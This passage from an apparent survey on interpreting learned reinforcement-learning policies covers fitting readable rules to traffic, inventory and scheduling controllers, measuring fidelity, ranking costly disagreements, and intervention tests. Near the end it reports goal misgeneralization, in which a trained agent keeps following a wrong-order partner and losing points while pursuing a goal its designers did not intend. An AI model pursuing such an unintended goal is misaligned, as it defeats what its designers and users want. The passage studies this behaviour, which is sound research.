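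The pressures are on a normalized scale, and the offsets for phases 0 to 3 are 0.42, 0.42, 0.24 and −0.34. Suppose phase 0 serves two directions with pressures of 0.5 each, and phase 3 serves two with pressures of 0.9 and 0. MaxPressure picks phase 0, by 1.0 to 0.9. The formula without offsets picks phase 3, by 1.8 to 1.5, because one of that phase's directions is badly congested. With the offsets, the formula picks phase 0, by 1.92 to 1.46.

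Only the differences between offsets matter, since adding the same number to all four changes nothing. The gap of 0.76 between phases 0 and 3 is about five times the bonus for the current phase, so the offsets are a substantial correction. They are also the least informative part of the rule, because each term of the formula describes something about the traffic, while an offset shows only that the controller favours a phase. An offset may stand in for something the formula omits, such as the usual demand on a particular road.

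#### How the search finds a rule

Xie and colleagues call the learned controller the teacher. Their fidelity measure, F, is the ordinary agreement rate, pooled over the logged decisions at all junctions. The search for a rule has five steps:

1. A language model writes five candidate formulas from a description of the teacher's inputs.
2. A program checks that each formula runs, gives finite numbers and respects basic traffic principles. The language model repairs those that fail.
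3. For each junction, an optimizer adjusts the offsets by trial and error to maximize F.
4. The rule runs the signals in a simulation. Its overall score is J = F + exp(min(Δ, 0)), where Δ is the proportion by which its average travel time is shorter than the teacher's. A rule that is slower than the teacher has a negative Δ and loses points, but a faster one gains nothing extra.
5. The language model revises each formula in the light of its results. A revised version replaces its parent only if J is higher, and the search stops after five rounds.

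The results for Hangzhou3 were:

| Controller | Matches the teacher | Average travel time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Teacher | – | 86.01 s |
| Fitted rule | 93% | 84.04 s |
| MaxPressure | 81% | 103.98 s |

The fitted rule scores J = 1.93, while MaxPressure would score about 1.62 because its mismatches and longer travel time both count against it.

#### Reading the 93 per cent

The fitted rule has an advantage over MaxPressure because its offsets were tuned on the same decisions used to measure fidelity. Hangzhou3 is also a single junction, so the result does not show how well such a rule captures coordination between signals. Fidelity is unusually high there too. For teachers of the same design, it averaged 89 per cent over five traffic patterns on Hangzhou3, compared with 76 and 74 per cent on two other single junctions and between 58 and 79 per cent on four networks of 5 to 48 junctions.

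J rewards short travel times as well as matching the teacher, so the search can select a rule that runs the junction well over one that imitates the teacher more closely. Xie and colleagues measured this effect across 175 combinations of teacher, road network and traffic pattern.

| Search rewards | Average fidelity | Travel time compared with the teacher |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fidelity only | 0.68 | 14% longer |
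| Both | 0.64 | 8% shorter |
| Performance only | 0.55 | 13% shorter |

A search that optimizes fidelity alone is better for describing the teacher, while the joint score makes more sense for replacing it.

The checks in the second step can also hide flaws in the teacher. They reject any formula in which a phase's score falls as demand for that phase rises, or in which a phase scores lower because it is already green. These requirements are sensible for a rule that will control traffic, but if the teacher tended to neglect a growing queue, no permitted formula could reproduce that flaw. The fitted rule would still look reasonable, and the only sign of the problem would be its lower fidelity.

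Across the same 175 combinations, the offsets raised average fidelity from 0.55 to 0.64 without improving travel times. The offsets could reflect real local patterns in the teachers' behavior or merely fit chance features of the logged runs. Measuring fidelity on new runs would distinguish these possibilities.

Low fidelity doesn't prove that a teacher is too complicated for a short rule, either. One teacher only decides whether to keep the current phase or switch to the next. The rules fitted to it earlier reached 84 per cent fidelity, but they scored each phase by its own demand alone, while the teacher receives the demand on both the green and the red side. When Xie and colleagues let the formulas use both, fidelity rose to 94 per cent, and travel times went from 18 per cent longer than the teacher's to about 3 per cent shorter. For another teacher, doubling the number of candidates and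 rounds raised fidelity from 0.64 to 0.71.

### Testing the form of a rule

Many rules contain a number, such as a weight, a threshold or a target. If a learned policy disagrees with such a rule, either the rule has the wrong form or the number is wrong. The form can be tested separately by changing one input at a time and watching how the action changes.

A clear example comes from a single agent that orders stock, in Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*. In the simplest version of the task, orders arrive at once, unsold units stay in stock and unmet demand is lost. Theory shows that the best policy is an order-up-to rule:

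order = max(target − stock, 0).

The target is the stock level that covers demand in a fraction u/(u + o) of periods, where u is the cost of being one unit short and o is the cost of having one unit too many. If a missing unit costs 9 and a surplus unit costs 1, the shop should stock enough to meet demand in 90 per cent of periods.

The researchers trained a network on 40,000 simulated products. Its inputs were each product's costs, current stock and demand over the previous 32 periods, and its training made no use of order-up-to rules or targets. They then picked three products at random, varied the stock level while holding everything else fixed, and recorded the network's orders.

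Under an order-up-to rule, each extra unit in stock reduces the order by exactly one, so a graph of orders against stock should have a slope of −1 until orders reach zero. A policy that always ordered the same amount would give a slope of 0, and one that closed half the gap to its target each time would give −½. The network's graphs were almost perfectly straight lines with a slope of −1. This supports the form of the rule whatever target the network uses for a product. Calculating an agreement rate would have required choosing a target first.

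Once the form holds, the target equals the order placed when the stock is zero. Maggiar and colleagues used this to find the network's targets for 1,000 products. The targets matched the optimal ones well, though less closely for products with erratic demand. The network's average reward was within 0.5 per cent of the optimum.

The slopes come from only three products, at one moment each. An order-up-to rule is also optimal in this task, so any policy that earns nearly the maximum has to behave much like one in common situations. This makes the resemblance less surprising than it would be in other tasks. The test is still stronger than a comparison of scores because it shows how the network responds across a range of stock levels.

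The same approach works for the parcel robots. In three test layouts, robot A is in cell 1, robot B is in cell 8 and one parcel is in cell 7, while the other parcel is in cell 10, 11 or 12. B always goes left under Nearest and right under Split. Under the weighted score, B goes right only if w is above 1/3 for cell 10, 1/2 for cell 11 and 3/5 for cell 12. If the learned policy sends B right for cell 11 but left for cell 12, neither simple rule fits, and a weighted score fits only if w is between 1/2 and 3/5. A few more layouts could narrow this range or show that no single weight works.

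### Controllers that choose among named rules

Some engineers build the rules into the controller. At each decision, a network picks a dispatching rule, such as "shortest processing time", from a menu, and that rule determines which job goes next. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) presents one such controller for a single agent and describes its choices as inherently explainable. For example, if the network gives the rule "most total work remaining" a probability of 80 per cent, the paper interprets this as a preference for jobs with a lot of work left.

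A neural network still chooses the rule, so the rule's name explains how the controller got from the rule to the job, but not why the network picked that rule over another. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) makes the same objection to neural networks that select rules. The controller can act only through named rules, so it means little that every decision matches one.

The rule's name can even be arbitrary, because the network's choice between two rules has no immediate effect when both would select the same job. The job-shop study reports states in which two rules had similar high probabilities and alternating between them left the finishing time unchanged. The study also tested seven rules separately on eight benchmark problems. Three of them ("first in, first out", "shortest processing sequence" and "longest waiting time") gave identical finishing times on all eight,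 which suggests that they mostly pick the same jobs. A chart of the controller's rule choices could therefore show constant switching between these three rules even if the schedule followed a single pattern.

It is better to group the rules by the job they choose in each state, just as one would group pressure weights that lead to the same phase. Even then, a choice shows only that the controller ranked one group of rules above the others.

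The timing of rule choices also makes the policy harder to explain. The job-shop controller normally keeps each rule for five decisions in a row, so four of every five decisions follow a rule that the network chose in an earlier state. This gave a shorter average finishing time than choosing a rule at every decision (2,860 against 2,915). But the network may have picked a rule for its effect over all five decisions, so the state at any one of them may not explain the choice.

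#### Making the choice of rule readable

Hu, Zhang and Baier replace the network with a short program. One of their programs chooses among three rules:

- If 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST is above zero, take the job with the most work remaining.
- Otherwise, if a similar sum with different weights is above zero, take the job with the fewest operations remaining.
- Otherwise, take the job with the shortest processing time.

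AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are available. LD measures how evenly the machines' loads are balanced, JD does the same for the jobs' remaining times, and ST for the shortest remaining operations. A reader can work out what would change a decision. For example, if the share of free machines rises from half to all and nothing else changes, the first sum falls by 0.42, which makes the first rule less likely.

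The program is easier to interpret than a network, but it is still hard to say when it prefers each rule, because its two conditions contain twelve numbers and the five measurements usually change together. The researchers trained these programs directly on the scheduling task, so they don't describe any existing network. In all 16 groups of benchmark problems, the programs produced shorter schedules than a network trained to choose among the same five rules, so using a readable policy did not worsen performance here.

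Decision trees can describe an existing team in a similar way. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an agent's observation to choose an action. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) fits one tree to each learned agent. It notes that fitting the trees without coordination reduces the team's performance, because each tree then has to work with other imperfect trees instead of the original agents.

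Their method uses a shared sample of states for all the trees in a team. A state's chance of entering the sample is proportional to

V(o) − min Q(o, a),

where V(o) is the average value that the original agents expect from observation o, and min Q(o, a) is the average value after the team's worst possible joint action a. States in which a bad joint move would cost the team a lot therefore appear often, and states in which nothing much is at stake appear rarely. Such trees may copy the team well where coordination matters and badly elsewhere. An agreement rate over ordinary runs could then understate how well they capture the coordination, while fidelity on the weighted sample could overstate how well they describe normal behaviour.

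Some of the states also come from runs that the trees control, with the original networks supplying the correct actions. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that small single-agent policies earned less reward when they learned only from states their teacher visited than when they also learned from states they reached themselves. This difference matters most when the small policy will replace its teacher.

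### More rules, closer fit

Adding rules, terms or branches can nearly always raise fidelity on the decisions used for fitting. Kazhdan and colleagues give an extreme example in Mountain Car, a single-agent task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They divided the car's position and velocity into 20 ranges each and wrote a rule for every combination of position, velocity and action, for a total of 20 × 20 × 3 = 1,200 rules. The extracted model matched the network in 93 per cent of decisions, better than any of the three Takeaway models. But a list of 1,200 rules amounts to a lookup table, and the researchers used a picture of the whole policy to interpret it.

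Readability also depends on what the reader wants to know. Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 small single-agent policies and measured the time needed to compute one action, as a proxy for the human effort of following one decision, and program size, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. A large decision tree computes each action quickly, because each decision follows only one branch, but it is a long program to read. It might satisfy an operator who asks why a signal changed just now, but not an engineer who wants to know what the controller does in general.

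No single type of policy gave the best balance of readability and reward across all the tasks. A small network did best at landing a spacecraft, and a tree did best at the video game Pong. Simpler policies sometimes earned as much reward as complex ones, or more, possibly because simplicity keeps a policy from fitting accidents in its training data. However, a simple policy that earns more reward than its teacher may do so by behaving differently, which makes it a less accurate description of the teacher.

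Overfitting is a particular danger when researchers look for conditions to explain exceptions. Suppose a log has six diagnostic decisions, in which a robot followed Nearest three times and Split three times. A condition unrelated to the robot's choice that holds in half of all states has a 1 in 32 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. A researcher who tries 100 such conditions can expect about three of them to do this. Each would produce a plausible switching rule with perfect fidelity on those six decisions.

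Even without a search for conditions, a large set of rules makes it easy to explain any decision afterwards. If each rule picks independently and at random from five actions, the chance that at least one rule matches a given action is 67 per cent with five rules and 89 per cent with ten. The share of decisions that at least one rule can explain therefore doesn't measure fidelity. The combined model must select a single action before that action is compared with the learned policy's.

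Testing on new runs guards against overfitting, as it does for rules written after watching a policy. Splitting a single run between fitting and testing is not enough, because the fitting data would contain near-copies of the test cases. Reporting fidelity for models of several sizes also helps. If three rules match 88 per cent of new decisions and thirty rules match 90 per cent, most readers will learn more from the three-rule model.

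A short formula can be hard to read too, but it is sometimes possible to turn it into a simpler rule and test that. One of Xie and colleagues' formulas for the keep-or-switch controller matches its teacher in 99 per cent of decisions on one task. It switches the signal when

r·log(1 + r)/(g + 1) > g/√(g + 1),

where g is the demand on the green side and r the demand on the red side. If these are vehicle counts, the logarithm is natural and any offsets are left out, the signal switches at 4 vehicles on the red side when there are 3 on the green side, at 11 when there are 8, and at 20 when there are 15. In this range the formula amounts to "switch when the red side has about a third more vehicles than the green side". This rule would probably match the teacher slightly less often, and measuring its fidelity on new runs would show how much accuracy the plainer wording costs.

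## Finding the disagreements that matter

An agreement rate counts every decision equally, so a policy with a higher rate can still lose more points. Suppose policy X differs from a rule in 10 of 1,000 decisions and loses 50 points each time. Policy Y differs from the same rule in 100 of 1,000 decisions and loses 0.1 points each time. X agrees with the rule 99 per cent of the time and loses 500 points, while Y agrees 90 per cent of the time and loses 10.

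### What a single decision costs

Two quantities are needed to put a cost on one decision. V_h(s) is the expected return from following the rule h from state s onwards. Q_h(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a once in that state and following the rule afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage of the action:

Adv_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s).

The advantage is negative when the action is worse than the rule's choice, positive when it is better, and zero when the two are equally good.

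The performance difference lemma connects these single decisions to the whole return. For a learned policy π and a rule h that each choose one action per state,

G(π) − G(h) = Σ n_π(s) Adv_h(s, π(s)),

where G is the expected return, n_π(s) is the average number of times a run of π visits state s, and the sum covers all states. With discounting, later visits count for less. Where the two policies agree, the advantage is zero, so the entire gap in return comes from the disagreement states, weighted by how often the learned policy visits them. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits the lemma to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford in 2002.

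The proof is short, and *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives it for the discounted case. An advantage equals the expected reward for one step plus the resulting change in V_h. When we add up the advantages along a run of π, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward that π earns minus the value of the starting state under h. This difference is the gap in return.

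The parcel robots provide a small check, with Nearest in place of the learned policy and Split as the rule. In the earlier layout with robot A in cell 5, robot B in cell 8 and parcels in cells 7 and 12, Nearest earns 1.4 points and Split earns 1.6. At the first step, Nearest sends B left where Split would send it right. This makes the run two steps longer, so the disagreement has an advantage of −0.2. At each of the next five steps, Nearest sends A towards cell 12 where Split would make it wait. A never reaches cell 12 before B, so these five disagreements have an advantage of 0. The total of −0.2 equals the gap between the two scores, so only the first disagreement matters, although the rules disagree at all six steps.

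The lemma uses states from one policy's runs and advantages from the other policy, and mixing these up can reverse a conclusion. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an invented example in which a "teacher" and a "student" choose between two routes. The teacher takes route 1 with probability 0.8 and the student with probability 0.2.

| | Success after route 1 | Success after route 2 | Overall success |
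|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Teacher | 95% | 90% | 94% |
| Student | 10% | 80% | 66% |

If the student copies the teacher's choice of route but then follows its own policy, its success rate falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 24 per cent, because Route 1 is the better choice only for a policy that can reliably finish it.

### Changing one agent in a team

The lemma also holds for a team if π and h are joint policies and each action is a joint action. To measure how much worse the team does when one robot departs from a rule, the researcher has to hold the other robots' policies fixed. Those robots may still act differently in response, so replaying their recorded moves could give the wrong answer.

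When several robots depart from the rule at once, their separate costs don't simply add up. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) shows how to split a joint advantage into one term per agent. For two robots, it becomes

Adv(s, a_A, a_B) = Adv(s, a_A) + Adv(s, a_B given a_A).

The first term is the effect of changing A's action while B keeps to its policy. The second is the effect of then changing B's action as well.

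Suppose two robots, A and B, meet in an aisle. The rule makes both pass on the left, and the learned policies make both pass on the right. A collision costs 5 points. Changing only A's action causes a collision, so A's term is −5. Changing B's action too prevents it, so B's term is +5, and the joint advantage is 0. If we change B first, the two terms swap. A researcher who looked only at the −5 would wrongly blame one robot, so for departures from a convention, the joint advantage is the figure to report.

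### Weighting agreement by consequences

One way to include consequences in an agreement rate is to weight each state by what is at stake there:

weighted agreement = Σ w(s)m(s) / Σ w(s).

As before, m(s) is 1 if the policies agree and 0 if they don't. The weight w(s) could be the difference in value between the best and worst actions, similar to the weight Chen and colleagues used to choose states for their decision trees, but this would give some harmless disagreements a large weight. If two of three routes are equally safe and the third leads off a ledge, two policies that take different safe routes score as badly as if one had gone off the ledge.

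It is more informative to add up the advantages of the actual disagreements, with separate totals for losses and gains so that they don't cancel out.

Ties are a practical problem in robotics. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared the actions of robot-arm policies with human demonstrations. Where the demonstrator could reasonably have moved in two ways, the comparison penalized some policies for choosing the other one. The policy with the largest action error had the highest success rate among the models trained from scratch, though success rates from ten trials are uncertain by about 15 percentage points. These policies learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, but the same scoring problem arises when a parcel robot has equally short routes to choose from.

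In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) took consequences into account when fitting a readable model to a single learned controller. The controller adjusts the output of a simulated Belgian offshore wind farm every minute. Every 15 minutes, the farm earns or pays money for deviating from its schedule, depending on whether the deviation helped to balance the grid. The readable model adds up a few curves and heat maps, each showing the effect of one input or a pair of inputs.

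In the weighted version of the model, imitation errors count for more in periods when the learned controller earned more than a simple price rule. That rule cuts output when the estimated price is below −€186 per megawatt-hour, produces as much as possible when it is above €230, and otherwise keeps to the schedule. Bruninx and colleagues compare the controller's profits with the rule's because some periods lose money under any controller, for example when there is less wind than forecast.

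| Controller | Fit to the learned controller (R²) | Cost per megawatt per 15 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learned controller | – | €0.21 |
| Readable model, weighted | 0.57 | €0.58 |
| Readable model, unweighted | 0.57 | €0.63 |
| Price rule | – | €1.47 |

The two readable models reproduce the same share of the variation in the learned controller's actions (R²) and have the same average error, but one costs 8 per cent less to run.

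Like Xie and colleagues' joint score, this weighting is better for replacing a controller than for explaining it. It gives the least weight to the periods in which the controller did worst compared with the price rule, so the readable model may leave out the controller's mistakes. To explain the controller, the weighting should count large losses as much as large gains.

### Showing people where two agents diverge

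A total cost doesn't tell a reader what the policies do differently. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, presented an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS that picks out a few important disagreements between two learned agents and shows them as short videos. It works as follows:

1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. In every state, the program also works out what the other agent would do.
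2. When the two actions differ, the program saves the state and lets the other agent play on from there for a few steps.
3. The program restores the saved state, and the leader continues from there.
4. After a number of games the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which states come up.
5. The program ranks the disagreements by importance and selects five, leaving out those that overlap too much or that begin or end in the same state as another.

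Amitai and Amir propose two kinds of importance measure, both based on the agents' own Q-values after rescaling them to a common range. The measure called "Better Than You" looks only at the disagreement state. It defines an agent's confidence in an action as

C(s, a) = Q(s, a) / Σ Q(s, b),

where the sum covers all the available actions b. If L is the leader, D is the other agent, and a_L and a_D are their chosen actions, the importance is

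|C_L(s, a_L) − C_L(s, a_D)| + |C_D(s, a_D) − C_D(s, a_L)|.

The disagreement score is large when each agent rates the other's action far below its own. Confidence is an action's value divided by the sum of the values, so it behaves like a probability only if all the values are positive. With values of 0.5 and −0.4, the confidence in the better action is 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is too large to be a probability.

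Strong disagreement may also come to nothing. Two cars can overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place. The other measure, last-state importance, therefore compares the states that the agents reach after a fixed number of steps:

|V(last state of L) − V(last state of D)|,

where V is the sum of the two agents' valuations. Amitai and Amir used this measure in their user studies. One weakness is that it ignores rewards earned on the way. A parcel robot that has just collected a parcel has less left to earn, so its last state can look worse than that of a robot that has collected nothing. Adding the rewards earned during those steps would correct this.

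#### Whether the videos help

In the first user study, 74 people watched agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and chose the better player in each of three pairs. Some saw disagreement videos. Others saw videos made by HIGHLIGHTS, an earlier method that summarizes each agent separately by showing states where its best action is worth much more than its second best. People who saw disagreement videos picked the better player significantly more often in all three pairs. The HIGHLIGHTS videos could be misleading. In one clip, the best agent jumped back and forth between logs, and some viewers thought it was indecisive.

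The second study provides weaker evidence. It asked 45 people about the driving styles of simulated cars, such as which one gave higher priority to keeping its distance. Disagreement videos did significantly better in one of the two comparisons, mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS video of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. They did somewhat worse on one question in the other comparison, but not significantly. The disagreement videos did not make people significantly more confident or more satisfied in either study.

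*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) selected examples by actual scores instead of value estimates. Its 280 participants corrected an agent's moves in a grid game with coloured balls and lava. After each round, the program proposed whichever of a small set of trained policies agreed most with the corrections so far. High agreement didn't guarantee a better policy. In a group that received every update automatically, the new policy had a higher average score over 18 boards in only 65 per cent of comparisons.

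The other groups watched the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the change. When the new policy was worse on average, people who saw the board with the largest difference in scores made the right choice 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for people who saw the board they had just corrected. Showing the largest difference can also mislead viewers, because a policy can do badly on one unusual board and still be better overall. A few randomly chosen examples would help viewers judge how typical that board is.

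For teams, it also matters whether viewers see the agents together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a user study in which people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with a joint summary of a team, but 3.1 with a separate graph for each agent. The separate graphs could show each agent's most likely sequence of tasks even when those sequences were unlikely to occur together. The study summarized one team at a time, but videos that show only one robot's disagreements would have the same problem.

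### Turning disagreements into preferences

Videos leave the viewer to work out what the disagreements have in common. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead produce a sentence about what each agent prefers. They collect disagreements in the same way as Amitai and Amir, but keep only those that seem to reflect a difference in preference and not in ability. A disagreement has to meet three conditions:

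- Both agents are confident. The method converts each agent's Q-values into probabilities, and the average of the two agents' highest probabilities has to exceed 0.8.
- The agents rate the disagreement state almost equally, within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- After both have played on for up to ten steps, each agent rates the state it has reached about as highly as the other rates its own, again within 0.1.

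Two agents that have equally good prospects and then do equally well by different routes probably have different preferences. For each feature of the final states, such as speed, a statistical test checks whether the agents' averages differ. Features with a significant difference go into a sentence of the form "policy A prefers states with smaller v than policy B".

Gajcin and colleagues tested this on a simulated car merging into a lane next to another car. They compared a cautious policy, which merges behind the other car, with four policies whose rewards gave increasing weight to progress along the road.

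| Weight on progress | All disagreements | Classed as preferences |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The policy with weight 1 also merged behind the other car, while the rest merged in front, so the counts fit the behaviour. Pairs of policies trained on the same reward disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times, but none of these disagreements counted as preferences, and neither did any disagreement with a barely trained policy.

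The final sentences are less convincing than the counts. In one example, the cautious policy "prefers" a lower speed and a position less far along the road, but also a smaller heading and a larger steering angle, which are hard to interpret. The sentence doesn't include the sizes of these differences, and with hundreds of disagreements even a tiny difference can pass the test. It also doesn't show whether a difference is a goal or a side effect. A car that slows down to be safe will end up less far along the road even if its policy doesn't favour such positions.

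### When one policy is a hand-written rule

Both methods need a value function from each agent, and a hand-written rule doesn't have one. Split chooses a move without rating the alternatives or estimating how good a state is, so there is no confidence to calculate.

Judging disagreements only by the network's value estimates is unfair to the hand-written rule. If the learned policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value, the rule's action can never score higher. Every disagreement will then look like a tie or a success for the network, even when the network is wrong.

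A simulator that can restore saved states avoids this problem. From each disagreement state, the researcher follows the rule to the end of the run and records the return. The researcher then restores the state and the rule's memory, takes the learned policy's action once, and follows the rule for the rest of the run. The average difference in return over repeated runs estimates Adv_h, the quantity that the lemma sums.

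Small differences in return between the two branches can take many runs to detect. If returns from a state have a standard deviation of 2 points, estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.05 points takes 3,200 independent runs of each branch. Using the same random events in both branches usually reduces this number. A difference of 50 points shows up after a handful of runs, so the most serious disagreements are also the quickest to find.

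For a video, the learned policy should stay in control of its own branch, as in DISAGREEMENTS, because viewers want to see what it does next. But the gaps between such branches can't be added. If the learned policy makes two mistakes in a run, each losing 5 points, the gap is 10 points when measured from the first mistake and 5 when measured from the second. Their sum, 15, counts the second mistake twice.

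Measured returns can also replace the agents' ratings in Gajcin and colleagues' method. The researcher would select disagreements in which both branches have about the same return, and compare the states they lead to. This might show, for example, that the learned robots tend to finish nearer the middle of the grid than they would under Split.

Some other tools already work without a value function for the rule. With *TalkToAgent* (2025), a user describes a simple controller in words, such as one that switches between two settings, and a language model writes the code. The tool then simulates the controller so that the user can compare its outcomes with those of the learned policy. *BXRL* (2026) proposes a method that starts from an unwanted behaviour, such as collisions, and looks for the smallest change to the learned policy that would make it rarer. If the rule already acts differently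 from the learned policy in the states where the policy's actions would have to change, those disagreements deserve attention first.

When there are too many disagreements to simulate separately, the method in *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) can help to sort them. In each of many runs, it replaces the learned policy's action with a default in a random selection of states and records whether the run succeeds. States rank highly if runs tend to succeed with the policy's own action and fail with the default. Pouget and colleagues mainly used "repeat the previous action" as the default, but the default can be a complete policy, so a hand-written rule would work too. In the pole-balancing task, keeping the policy's own action in the top 31 per cent of states was enough to recover 90 per cent of its score. With a random ranking, this took 65 per cent of the states.

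In one comparison, a good and a bad pole-balancing policy chose the same action in 80 per cent of cases within the top tenth of states ranked by importance. Policies therefore don't always differ in important states, which is a reason to rank the disagreements themselves.

### Three disagreements between the parcel robots and Split

In the log of 1,000 parcel decisions, the learned robots agreed with Split 95 per cent of the time, which leaves 50 disagreements. Suppose a researcher estimates the advantage of each and shows a reader three of them: the most harmful, the most beneficial and one chosen at random. In all three, robot B is in cell 8 with a parcel next to it in cell 7. Split would send B right, towards the other parcel, but the learned policy sends it left.

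| How chosen | Robot A | Other parcel | Steps if B goes right | Steps if B goes left | Advantage of going left |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Costliest | Cell 5 | Cell 12 | 4 | 6 | −0.2 |
| Random | Cell 1 | Cell 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Most beneficial | Cell 1 | Cell 10 | 5 | 4 | +0.1 |

The last row improves because Split minimizes total distance rather than time. It sends B to cell 10 and leaves cell 7 to A. But A is so far away that B is still the closer robot after reaching cell 10, so B has to go back to cell 7. B saves a step by taking the adjacent parcel in cell 7 first.

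The 95 per cent figure would be the same if the 50 disagreements were random slips, but the three examples point to the exception suggested earlier, in which a robot takes any parcel next to it. Taking the parcel is harmless or even useful when A is far away, but wasteful when A is close. An engineer improving the team would know to look at how B responds to A's position.

Three examples can't establish the pattern, but the researcher can test it by putting the parcels in cells 7 and 12, placing A in each cell from 1 to 6, and seeing whether B ever turns right. Going left loses no points if A is in cell 1, 0.1 points if A is in cell 2, and 0.2 points if A is in cells 3 to 6. The researcher should also search the 950 agreements for cases in which a robot left an adjacent parcel to its partner, because those cases won't be in a list of disagreements.

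## Testing whether the rule explains the behaviour

The parcel robots' log suggested the rule "take a parcel you are next to, otherwise follow Split". Even if this rule matched every new decision, that would only be a correlation on the states that occurred, and another rule might match the same decisions. For a stronger test, the researcher can intervene by changing the conditions, running the rule in place of the policy, or editing one preference while leaving the rest of the policy alone.

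### Rules that coincide in training

Two rules can produce the same actions throughout training and different actions later. Suppose the robots had trained only on rows in which robot A and one parcel start in the left half, and robot B and the other parcel start in the right half. Split and Halves then both send each robot to the parcel on its own side. Until one of the robots picks up a parcel, the robots' moves are identical under both rules, however many runs the researcher logs. Starting both parcels in the right half creates a diagnostic state that never occurred in training. Robot A sets off towards one of the parcels under Split but stands still under Halves.

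In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the Cultural General Intelligence Team trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world. The agent gained 1 point for entering the correct next sphere and lost 1 point for entering a wrong one. The correct order changed from episode to episode, and the agent had to discover it. A scripted "expert" bot that knew the order was present for part of the time. The agent learned to follow the bot and to repeat its route after it disappeared.

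"Visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow your partner" both describe this behaviour. The team tested whether the agent used the bot's demonstration. Each task has two equally good orders, one the reverse of the other, and the bot demonstrates only one of them. Over 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed went in the demonstrated direction. An agent that found the order by itself would sometimes have gone the other way, so the test rules out independent discovery. But it can't show which description fits the agent better, because both directions were correct.

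Pairing the agent with a bot that makes mistakes separates the possible explanations. The agent kept following the bot when it switched to a wrong route halfway through an episode. It also kept repeating a wrong route that the bot had shown before disappearing.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) paired the same agent with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing points, doing far worse than a random policy, which would usually score 0 or 1. The agent receives its own past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The designers' feedback was correct throughout training, and the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully in the new situation, but it pursued a goal the designers hadn't intended.

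The anti-expert test rules out "visit the spheres in the right order" as a general description of the agent's behaviour. It doesn't show that the network contains a goal of following its partner. Shah and colleagues call a task a goal if the agent's behaviour can be seen as performing it well, whether or not the agent represents the task internally. "Follow your partner" is also an incomplete description, since the agent must remember the route once the partner has gone.

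Changing the conditions is informative only if the policy still works well enough to follow one of the rules. When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Neither rule predicts this, so the failure is not evidence for either.

A policy's behaviour may also fall between the candidate rules. In another example from Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Only apples earn points, and collisions with monsters lose them. One version of the agent trained on 25-step runs, in which monsters were nearly always around, so "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" fitted its training equally well. In 200-step runs, it often destroyed all the monsters early on. It then collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step runs, but still collected some apples.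 Shah and colleagues place its behaviour partway between the two rules. The test changed only the length of the runs, which makes it about the easiest one available.

### Changing the partners

In a team, an agent's partners are among the most important conditions to vary. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which success seems to require watching other agents. At every step, four agents each choose an action and predict the actions of the other three, and they share a reward for correct predictions. Each agent sees what its two neighbours did at the previous step, so the obvious explanation for a high score is that the agents use this information to predict their neighbours' next actions.

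Tessera and colleagues tested this explanation by training some agents without observations. They also replaced two of the four agents in trained teams with agents that followed fixed policies.

| Type of agent | Score with training partners | Score with two partners replaced |
|---|---:|---:|
| Observations and memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
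| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others because the team could settle on a convention in which each agent acted as its partners had learned to expect. The convention failed when two partners stopped following it. In that test, the agents with observations did about as well as the blind ones, so they can't have been learning much from watching their neighbours.

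This result shows what the agents had learned but gives little evidence of what they could learn. Tessera and colleagues also trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions, starting each episode at a random point. Agents with observations and memory learned to identify the cycles and predict the next action. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed to predict these partners.

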